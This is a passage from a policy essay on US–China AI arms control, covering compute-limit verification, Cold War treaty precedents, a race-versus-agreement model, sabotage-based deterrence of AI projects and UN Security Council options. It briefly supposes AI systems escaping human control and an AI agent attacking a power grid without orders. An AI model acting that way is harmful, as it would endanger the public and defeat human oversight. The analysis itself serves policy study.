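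A limit on training runs can also miss improvements made after the main run. Developers can train a finished model further, or let it compute for longer before it answers, without necessarily exceeding the threshold. The 2025 draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training, a tenth of its limit for the main run. Longer computation is harder to limit, because ordinary customer use involves the same kind of computation. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so monitoring its use would mean watching far more places, as Barnett points out, and inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy.

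Rules on how armies use AI are the hardest to check. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A human who thinks carefully before approving each target would leave records similar to those of one who presses a button every two seconds. An inspector might confirm in a demonstration that a drone waits for permission, but its owner could change the software the next day.

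*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains why nuclear methods do not help much in checking compliance with an AI agreement. Inspectors under the INF Treaty used a sensor that measured neutrons, and experts from both countries could agree on what the reading meant. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do in battle. Researchers are trying to understand models by examining their internal workings, but this work does not yet produce conclusions that experts everywhere would accept.

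### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring instruments could make agreement less likely. He starts from the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, in which the access that reassures one government also exposes the other. AI worsens this trade-off because it can draw conclusions from data that seem harmless.

Even if each country reported only regular totals of chip use, a rival could learn over time how often a laboratory runs large experiments and how reliable its machines are. By combining the totals with satellite images, published papers and information on recruitment, the rival might work out when the next model is due. It can also keep the data and analyse them again years later with a better system.

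A government that fears its reports will be used for spying will hand over less data. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement in the other country can use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis might reveal more violations, but it would also reveal more secrets from every report, so both governments might end up further from agreement than they were with cruder tools.

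Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the system should separate the answer to the agreed question from all other information, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they see. The inspected country should also be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow tasks, but Daley notes that nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants specialists from both countries to test the equipment jointly before negotiating positions harden, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable form of cheating as a fatal flaw.

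Each step of this argument has a good historical basis, but the loop as a whole is Daley's inference. The INF talks are a counterexample, since American officials reduced their demands once they faced inspections at home. Negotiators can break the loop if both sides accept some doubt.

Some of Scher and Thiergart's crude methods also come close to meeting Daley's requirement. An inspector who checks that a cable is slow, or that a machine is off, learns almost nothing about the model, but the inspected country loses computing power. A government might accept that loss for a few sites or a few months, but probably not for its whole AI industry.

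### A hundred days to respond

Evidence of a violation is useful only if it arrives in time for somebody to act. Daley writes that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

Suppose an undeclared run begins on the first day of a two-week reporting period, and a discrepancy appears in the company's logs on day 14. Auditors take ten days to rule out an innocent error, and inspectors reach the site a week later, on day 31. If the developer is using 290,000 chips, the run is less than a third complete, and the governments have more than two months to stop it. But if the developer uses all of Colossus 2, the run takes only 19 days, and the model is finished 12 days before the inspectors arrive.

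Using more chips for a training run makes the site easier to detect but shortens the run, leaving less time to respond. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers may add chips instead. Construction gives earlier warning, because a very large site takes about two years to build, but once it is open, any large data centre could host a forbidden run at short notice.

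Daley wants continuous monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with closer inspection and could extend to losing access to the other country's market. Continuous monitoring depends on instruments that are still in trials, but the two governments could agree on the challenge procedure and penalties without those instruments. In the example, this would save time between discovering the discrepancy and deciding how to respond.

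## When do rival powers accept limits on themselves?

Washington and Moscow first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up and each country could destroy the other no matter who fired first. More missiles would have cost a great deal and changed little, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Few of these conditions hold for AI. Trump believes the United States is well ahead and should stay there, while China's leaders believe they can catch up. Even perfect inspections would be of little use while both governments would rather keep racing.

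### The bargain of 1972

The United States stopped adding land-based missile launchers in 1967, at 1,054. The Soviet Union kept building and overtook it around the end of the decade. SALT I froze both countries' missile launchers for five years at roughly the numbers they had built or begun. On land, that meant 1,054 American launchers and about 1,600 Soviet ones. President Nixon could accept the smaller number because the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Cameron (2020) describes the result as approximate parity, which left neither side much hope of destroying the other's missiles in a surprise attack.

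The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, deliberately kept both countries vulnerable. A missile defence that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. A government facing such a defence would have more reason to fear a first strike, and would build extra missiles to be sure that enough got through. The treaty therefore banned nationwide defences and allowed each country only two small sites, later reduced to one.

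Soviet leaders took time to accept this reasoning. When McNamara urged them in 1967 to give up missile defences, the premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily replied that defence was moral and aggression immoral, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. Real negotiation began only once the Soviet Union was close to parity. Washington's decision later in 1967 to build its own missile defence probably helped too, because it gave Moscow something to bargain for.

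The ABM Treaty also saved both governments money. An attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, so a race between them would have been expensive and probably futile. The Senate had come within one vote of stopping the American missile defense system in 1969, so Nixon was trading away a system that Congress might have stopped anyway. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. People who disagreed about the purpose of arms control could therefore support the same text.

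But SALT I did not limit warheads, the fastest-moving part of the competition, and both countries added thousands of them during the 1970s. The treaty capped launchers, which the United States no longer wanted more of. Nothing in AI has levelled off as the demand for launchers had, and ChinaTalk considers it absurd to expect the United States or China to restrain its own AI development before an obvious plateau.

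Even rough parity was hard to defend in US domestic politics. After SALT I, Congress told the president that no future treaty should set lower ceilings for the United States than for the Soviet Union. An AI agreement would face the same demand, which would be harder to meet because AI has nothing as simple to count as launchers.

### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He wanted defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, a threat the treaty's negotiators had not had to consider in 1972. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The two countries later agreed on New START, so the end of the ABM Treaty did not immediately end limits on offensive weapons.

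Its logic still matters to Russia and China. In May 2025 they complained jointly about "Golden Dome", Trump's plan for a missile defence that would also work against equally matched opponents. ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025) reports that they said the plan denied the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. McNamara had once tried to convince Kosygin of the same connection.

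The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 mainly because it believed Russia was cheating. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the United States could not. A limit between two rivals becomes less attractive to both as a third country builds up its weapons.

The same problem has held up a replacement for New START, which also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two governments reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia had offered to observe the warhead limits for another year if the United States did too, and says Washington never answered. In October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the situation extremely dangerous and asked for urgent talks,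 according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

Trump wants a better deal that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because of this gap. A freeze at current numbers would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller. An equal ceiling near China's level would require the United States and Russia to give up almost nine-tenths of their warheads, while a ceiling near their level would allow China to expand its arsenal about eightfold.

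The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, proposes equal caps on particular types of warhead and missile, which would avoid some of this difficulty. But parity is harder to define for three countries than for two. If each wanted as many weapons as its two rivals combined, all three could be satisfied only if none had any. Peskov also wants to count British and French weapons, and President Macron has announced that France will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the total.

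Kimball (2026) points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three of the largest nuclear powers are upgrading their forces. China is in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in the mid-1960s, when it was far behind, was building quickly, and saw no reason to stop.

### Three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point joint declaration. Xinhua published the full text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The presidents promised to reform the UN, planned to supply more refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

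The declaration contains no limits on weapons, no timetable and no mention of AI. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but asked for disarmament diplomacy to follow it.

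The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a mixed record. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. The P5 repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a three-way dialogue is newer. China may find such a dialogue easier to accept than talks on arsenal size, since a country can discuss hotlines and launch notifications without agreeing to limit its weapons.

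It may also suit the order in which Beijing likes to negotiate. The United States has usually wanted to settle specific problems first, while China wants to start with the overall relationship, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*. Da Wei, a Chinese scholar, hopes the two presidents' agreement on "constructive strategic stability" will help overcome this difference. The phrase is vague enough for both governments to accept, which also means it commits neither to much.

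### When is an agreement better than racing?

A small model helps to explain why parity mattered in 1972 and what people disagree about now. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose a government can either race for the most powerful AI or sign an agreement to hold back. Racing is worth

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *rD*.

Here *p* is the government's chance of winning the race, *W* is the value of winning, and *L* is the value of losing. *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, and *r* is how much racing adds to the chance of such a catastrophe. Let *W* = 100, *L* = −50 and *D* = 1,000, and let the agreement be worth 20.

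A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70 before allowing for catastrophe. The agreement is worth 20, so the leader prefers it only if the added risk of catastrophe, *r*, is more than 5 percent (1,000*r* > 50). At even odds the race is worth 25, and an added risk of just over 0.5 percent is enough. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival cheats undetected and wins, as in the last column of the table, the agreement's value falls to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−50) = 6.

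| Chance of winning | Value of racing before the risk of catastrophe | Added risk above which a reliable agreement is better | The same, if the rival may cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 5% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 40 | 2% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 25 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 20% | −20 | Better at any risk | Better at any risk |

Two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than 100 percent, in which case at least one rival is overconfident. If both think they have a 70 percent chance, neither will sign an agreement unless it believes the added risk is above 3.5 percent. Satellite photographs made such overconfidence less likely in the 1970s because each superpower could count the other's launchers. Counting a rival's chips gives some idea of its chances in AI, but a better training method could quickly make that estimate wrong.

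China has refused limits on its nuclear arsenal and might well refuse them on AI, even though the bottom row suggests that a country far behind should sign at once. The model assumes the agreement is worth 20 to both sides, but a deal that froze China in second place might be worth −30 to its leaders. With a 20 percent chance of winning, they would then prefer to race unless racing added more than 1 percent to the risk of catastrophe.

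The calculation also changes if the alternative to racing is to stand aside while the rival wins. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race despite a high probability of catastrophe, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. In the example, standing aside is worth −50, so an evenly matched government would race until its own racing added more than 7.5 percent to the risk. If losing were ten times as bad, it would accept up to 30 percent. The same government would sign a reliable agreement at just over 0.5 percent. So a government that races despite serious danger may still welcome an agreement if it is confident that its rival will comply.

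The model leaves out many things, including allies, elections and the possibility of renegotiating later. It also uses a single value of *D* for every kind of catastrophe. Someone who expects human extinction would set *D* far higher than 1,000, and at 10,000 every risk in the table's third column falls to a tenth of its listed value.

### Who is winning, and how dangerous is it?

Trump's position corresponds to a high *p* and an *r* close to zero. According to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026), he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that negative forces were exaggerating risks that would never materialise. Two weeks later he compared the fears to hoaxes. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not working with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Racing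 is sensible given those beliefs, so an opponent of racing would have to show him that the US lead is smaller or the danger greater than he thinks.

CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent, by contrast, treated the lead as the reason talks were possible. The two views are compatible only if the talks do not require the leading country to give anything up, and so far they have not.

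At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats human extinction as a serious possibility. With *r* and *D* that high, even a country certain to win should stop, so it hardly matters who is ahead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, gives one reason why such estimates differ so much. He writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that Cold War negotiators basically knew what a nuclear weapon would do, whereas some experts expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy and others expect superintelligence within a few years.

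McGuire wants to change *p* by tightening export controls. In May 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms that year. He argues that tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, and that China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some of its own. He expects that China would keep to those limits for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

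History partly supports McGuire's argument. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had new medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the United States had no equivalent there. NATO began to deploy American ones in 1983, and four years later both superpowers agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles. This precedent differs from McGuire's proposal to widen a gap, because NATO's deployment closed one.

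A leader who feels humiliated may escalate even when bargaining would serve his interests better. In a book discussed by ChinaTalk, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that Khrushchev was ready to seek better relations with President Eisenhower in 1960, even after Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane, but changed course because Eisenhower publicly flaunted American spying capabilities.

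Under McGuire's plan, the larger American lead that makes China willing to sign also makes the United States less willing. In the table, when the American chance of winning rises from 60 to 80 percent, the risk at which Washington would prefer an agreement rises from 2 to 5 percent. McGuire expects the eventual deal to include modest limits on American models, but Trump has cited a much smaller lead as a reason to accept no limits.

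Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, think it is a mistake to seek negotiated limits at this stage. They want technical experts from the US and Chinese governments to meet regularly and exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks. Export controls and Chinese open-source models would stay off the agenda, and neither government would do anything in return for the other's actions. The two writers think the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, because each government already wanted to keep humans in control and they had only to negotiate how and when to say so.

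An exchange of this kind cannot make a government accept a limit it would reject on its own, but it could change what the governments believe about *r*. If American and Chinese testers ran the same experiments and found the same failures, officials in both capitals would find it harder to dismiss the danger as the other side's propaganda. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also favours talking but warns against signing anything, because talks can gradually lead to commitments that constrain only the side that honours them.

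In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further and reject AI arms control altogether, partly because they expect China to cheat. The prospect of cheating makes an agreement less valuable, but it does not make the race less dangerous. Better verification could in principle answer their objection, but the tools available in December 2026 cannot.

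### What Chinese strategists distrust

According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. This view is understandable, since China has usually been the weaker party. The magazine article *MAD problem* reports that Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear negotiations at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. Some also suspect that American laboratories talk about safety to control how AI develops, or that requests for safety data are a way to obtain Chinese secrets.

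These suspicions slow even easy agreements. Sullivan recalls that Biden and Xi's one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Part of the difficulty was that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would put China at odds with a friendly country.

Not everyone shares this distrust. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries should work together on governing AI. It has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019, and the two have published reports on the meaning of AI terms. Scholars are freer than generals to be friendly, but if Chinese officials wanted an agreement, they could consult people who had already discussed the subject with Americans.

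The two governments also lack the shared idea of a stable balance that Boudreaux and colleagues consider necessary for an AI agreement. In 1972 that idea was mutual vulnerability. Experts on AI are still debating where the danger lies. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether the main worry is the uncertain years before AI matches human abilities or the race itself. They also discuss whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities in more hands.

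### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a definition of stability modelled on mutual assured destruction, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. They reason that a rival close to building superintelligence will either lose control of the system or keep control and become overwhelmingly powerful. Either outcome would put other states in mortal danger, so those states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no government would openly try for dominance.

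The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate through cyberattacks to the bombing of data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone has planned it. To make the situation safer, they suggest that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see some of what happens inside them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States might threaten Chinese data centres if China pulled ahead, and should expect the same from Xi or Putin if it pulled ahead itself.

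MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name implies.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What a government must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Come close to superintelligence |
| How the rival knows | Missiles are on their way | Spies judge how far a project has got |
| The threatened response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
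| What makes it work | Neither side can disarm the other | Each side can disable the other's project |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND concentrates on the last row of the table. He argues that the Cold War never became open war between the superpowers because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation. MAIM, by contrast, would make a first strike official policy.

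*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had already listed practical objections. Neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to destroy them is hard to believe. Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there would be no obvious threshold at which a president should act. Each government would be close to paranoid about the other. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

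These objections apply more to bombing than to covert sabotage, which is cheaper, deniable and much easier to imagine. A government that expected sabotage would see less chance of winning, and so have more reason to sign an agreement. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because a company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and a government that discovers the sabotage may not know whether worse is coming.

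Cold War reasoning is also hard to apply to data centres. Nuclear strategists thought protecting missiles was stabilising, because a country confident it could retaliate did not need to fire early, but they thought protecting cities was destabilising. A data centre could be treated like a missile or like a city. If MAIM is right, governments should leave data centres exposed and perhaps limit their defences through a treaty like the ABM Treaty. Mazarr instead recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them, so that nobody is tempted to attack.

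Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its power grids, computer networks and emergency services against AI-related threats. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, which would give no country a sudden chance at dominance. He finds no sign yet that American or Chinese officials fear such a moment.

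If he is right about the pace, the fear that drives MAIM mostly disappears. But if one country does make a sudden leap, a promise not to attack will be hard to keep exactly when it matters. The disagreement can't be settled until AI develops further, and governments would have to choose a policy before then.

### Giving up something useful

Missiles earn nothing in peacetime, so when the superpowers stopped adding launchers and gave up missile defences, their governments saved money and ordinary citizens lost no services. Sullivan points out that a nuclear power station is fairly easy to distinguish from a bomb, whereas one AI model can advance scientific research, help the economy grow and assist with an attack. A limit on frontier AI would therefore also mean giving up medicines, software and profits.

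In the model, this lowers the value of the agreement. If each country lost 15 in growth by holding back, the agreement would be worth 5 instead of 20, and an evenly matched government would need to see an added risk of more than 2 percent, four times the earlier figure. Negotiators could reduce the loss by limiting only the largest new training runs and leaving existing models in use. But companies expect to earn the most from the most capable models, and Trump has said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

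The other difference from 1972 is that private companies develop frontier AI, whereas Nixon commanded every missile he agreed to limit. An American president who promised to limit frontier AI would have to impose those limits on several competing developers, using laws that might have to pass Congress and survive in court. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that these laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. An agreement between governments would end the race between superpowers but not automatically the one between companies.

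Charlie Andrade's student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) argues that private ownership is still manageable. He counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in both countries, most of them tied to the state. Governments can call in the heads of twenty laboratories by name, he says, whereas export controls had to deal with some 50,000 exporters who could reroute their goods. He thinks the chance will pass as Chinese companies sell their models in more countries and powerful open-weight models spread.

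Events in 2026 partly support his view. According to Brookings, the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 came only three days after the model's release. Washington can therefore already stop a model's release within days, but it has less control over what a company does with its own models. Andrade notes that the Pentagon banned the use of Claude after Anthropic demanded guarantees about its military uses, a kind of dispute that Nixon did not face with missiles.

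The usual politics of arms control are also reversed in AI. In the Cold War, arms manufacturers generally wanted to sell more weapons, and governments had to overrule them. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported a slower pace. Trump opposed it the next day. The companies risk little by supporting a slowdown that their government has ruled out, so their sincerity is hard to judge. But if they are sincere, an American president who changed his mind and backed a slowdown would already have the support of some of the companies' owners.

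## What could the Security Council enforce?

The Security Council can order every UN member to change its laws, but it cannot make a permanent member do anything that member opposes. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Amodei and Altman both told the Council in September 2026 that governments should act through it to set safeguards for AI. The Council's resolutions on nuclear weapons since 1968 are the best guide to how far such safeguards could reach.

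### Advice and orders

The United Nations Charter gives the Council two main ways to deal with conflicts. Under Chapter VI it can investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause friction between countries, and recommend a settlement, which nobody has to follow. Under Chapter VII it can issue orders that bind every member, but only after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 allows it to interrupt trade and "other means of communication", which could presumably include a country's access to foreign cloud computing. Article 42 allows it to use force if such measures would not be enough.

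The Charter also forbids the UN to intervene in a country's domestic affairs, and most governments would count regulating their own companies as a domestic affair. Enforcement measures under Chapter VII are exempt, so a binding order about AI companies would probably have to start with a finding that AI threatened the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and the Council's members have interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 they found that the Ebola epidemic in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no government or armed group had caused it. They could make the same finding about an AI agent that attacked a power grid without anyone's orders.

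A permanent member can veto a Chapter VII decision even when the decision concerns its own conduct. Under Chapter VI, a party to a dispute must abstain, but members have mostly ignored this rule, often by denying that they are in a "dispute". A permanent member can therefore use the veto to protect its own weapons and companies, as well as any ally or trading partner. The veto had a serious rationale in 1945, because sanctions against a great power might start the war that the UN existed to prevent. Baruch tried to remove the veto for atomic offences in 1946 but failed.

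### Promises to countries without the bomb

Countries that were about to give up nuclear weapons under the NPT wanted to know who would help them if somebody attacked them with one. In June 1968, shortly before the treaty opened for signature, the Council adopted resolution 255, with France and India among the five countries that abstained. The resolution recognised that a nuclear attack on such a country, or the threat of one, would require the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately. But the attacker would very likely be one of those members, and could veto the response.

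By April 1995 all five nuclear powers had said they would not use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none, though only China made the promise without exceptions. The Security Council took note of these statements in Resolution 984, a month before the treaty's members extended the NPT indefinitely. The timing suggests that the promises had some diplomatic value. Countries asked to forgo frontier AI would probably want a similar promise that nobody would use it against them, and they would have just as little means of enforcing that promise.

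### Laws for every state

The Security Council's Chapter VII orders normally dealt with a particular country or war until 28 September 2001. In resolution 1373, the Council addressed a type of behaviour wherever it occurred, ordering all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' money. It took the same approach to weapons of mass destruction in April 2004, two months after A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology.

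The Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids every state to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime for non-state actors to try to obtain them, or for anyone to assist or finance such attempts. They must control the relevant materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing their borders and licensing exports. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) points out that this includes a company that ships chemical weapons without its government's permission, as well as a terrorist group.

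The permanent members settled the resolution's text among themselves before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. They could agree because it required little of them. Britain already had the necessary laws, and at China's request the drafters dropped a clause on stopping suspicious ships by force. Poorer countries had much more to do. Governments were supposed to send a first report within six months, but after two years 62 of the 191 UN members had not sent one.

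### Sanctions, and a deal with a reversed veto

The Council took its strongest action against a nuclear programme in April 1991, after a war in which a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and admit inspectors to find and destroy them. Iraq was in no position to refuse, and no permanent member protected it.

North Korea was a harder case. The Council imposed sanctions within a week of the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, and the permanent members kept agreeing to tighten them until December 2017, when they limited its imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests in that time. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations, with 13 members in favour and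 China abstaining. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions are still law, but the Council lost its own investigators because a permanent member had started buying arms from North Korea.

The 2015 Iran agreement dealt with the veto more cleverly. The agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme, and Resolution 2231 endorsed it and lifted earlier UN sanctions. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them from returning. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the agreement's limits. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States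 had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

Iran, China and Russia called the restored sanctions void, and in October 2025 they declared that resolution 2231 had expired. Western governments hold that the sanctions last until the Council votes to end them. The reversed veto worked in the Council, but it could not stop Chinese refineries from buying Iranian oil.

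### Demands without penalties

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following month, the Security Council unanimously condemned the tests in resolution 1172 and called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them. The resolution imposed no penalty and did not invoke Chapter VII. Neither country has tested again, though both had announced moratoriums of their own, and each now has well over a hundred warheads. In 2008 all five permanent members nonetheless agreed, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to let India buy civilian nuclear technology. Israel has similarly ignored the Council's 1981 request to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

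The Council directed all these measures at weapons held outside the five permanent members, or at stopping others from getting them. It has sometimes encouraged the permanent members to disarm, as in resolution 1887 of 2009, but it has never ordered one of them to give up a warhead or admit an inspector. Pressure on other countries generally lasted only as long as the permanent members agreed. Iran is a partial exception, because in 2015 Russia and China accepted a procedure for restoring sanctions that they could not block ten years later.

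### A resolution 1540 for AI

Resolution 1540 is the most promising precedent for AI because it targets criminals and terrorists, whom no permanent member openly defends. The table outlines a hypothetical resolution on AI models with specified dangerous capabilities.

| | Resolution 1540 | AI version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Every state | Every state | Limits on governments' own AI programmes |
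| What it covers | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Models that could, say, guide a novice through making a biological weapon | An agreed test of when a model qualifies |
| New crimes | Making, acquiring or using the weapons, or helping others to | Stealing or trafficking such a model; publishing its weights without permission | A way to recall weights already published |
| Controls | Accounts, guards, border checks, export licences | Security standards for weights, identity checks on large cloud customers, licences for transfers abroad | Anything a customs officer could find |
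| Reports | To a committee of all fifteen Council members | The same, with serious incidents added | Inspectors |

Resolution 1540 already requires every state to punish anyone who makes a biological weapon, including someone who uses a chatbot to do it. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technology with both civilian and military uses. That is true of AI models themselves, but the resolution does cover weapons made with them. Amodei presented his proposed ban on making such weapons with AI as a narrow agreement that every country could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The ban would add fairly little to existing law unless it also specified what developers had to do to prevent this use of their models.

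Resolution 1540 also relies on existing institutions. It defines the materials to control by reference to treaties and national lists, and it leaves inspections to the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. An AI resolution would have to supply its own definitions, and somebody would have to revise them as models improved. The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs could give the Council scientific advice, but governments would still have to agree on the threshold.

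The words "lawful authority" would also cause problems. A factory that handles dangerous chemicals normally needs a licence, so it is clear when it lacks that authority. In a country that doesn't license AI, a developer who publishes a dangerous model has broken no rule. If drafters treated the absence of a rule as permission, the resolution would have the least effect in countries with the weakest laws. Otherwise, every country would have to start licensing AI.

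### Who would object

The United States would probably object to compulsory licensing first. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios told the Council that his government favoured "permissionless innovation" and that Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf. An American diplomat who supported the resolution could answer that, like Resolution 1540, it would let each parliament write its own law. The resolution's purpose is close to the one Bessent gave for the May talks with China. But it would still require Congress to pass a particular kind of law.

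China might accept duties on companies. Fu told the same meeting that technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, dpa-AFX reports. But his support for open-source development would give him reason to oppose export licences and any restriction on publishing weights, which would fall heavily on Moonshot and DeepSeek. Without those clauses, the resolution would punish the theft of a closed model but would not cover an equally dangerous model that anyone could download.

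Russia objects to the Council itself. In September 2026, as in 2025, its representative complained that Western countries dominate the Council, and wanted specialised UN bodies to handle AI. One such body, a group of experts in Geneva, had just agreed by consensus on a report with a working definition of autonomous weapons, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. Russia could still abstain, as it has no obvious interest in terrorists having such models.

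France and Britain would be the most likely sponsors. France's argument that AI spreads expertise in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons is already close to the finding that Chapter VII requires.

### Why it could not restrain the leading developers

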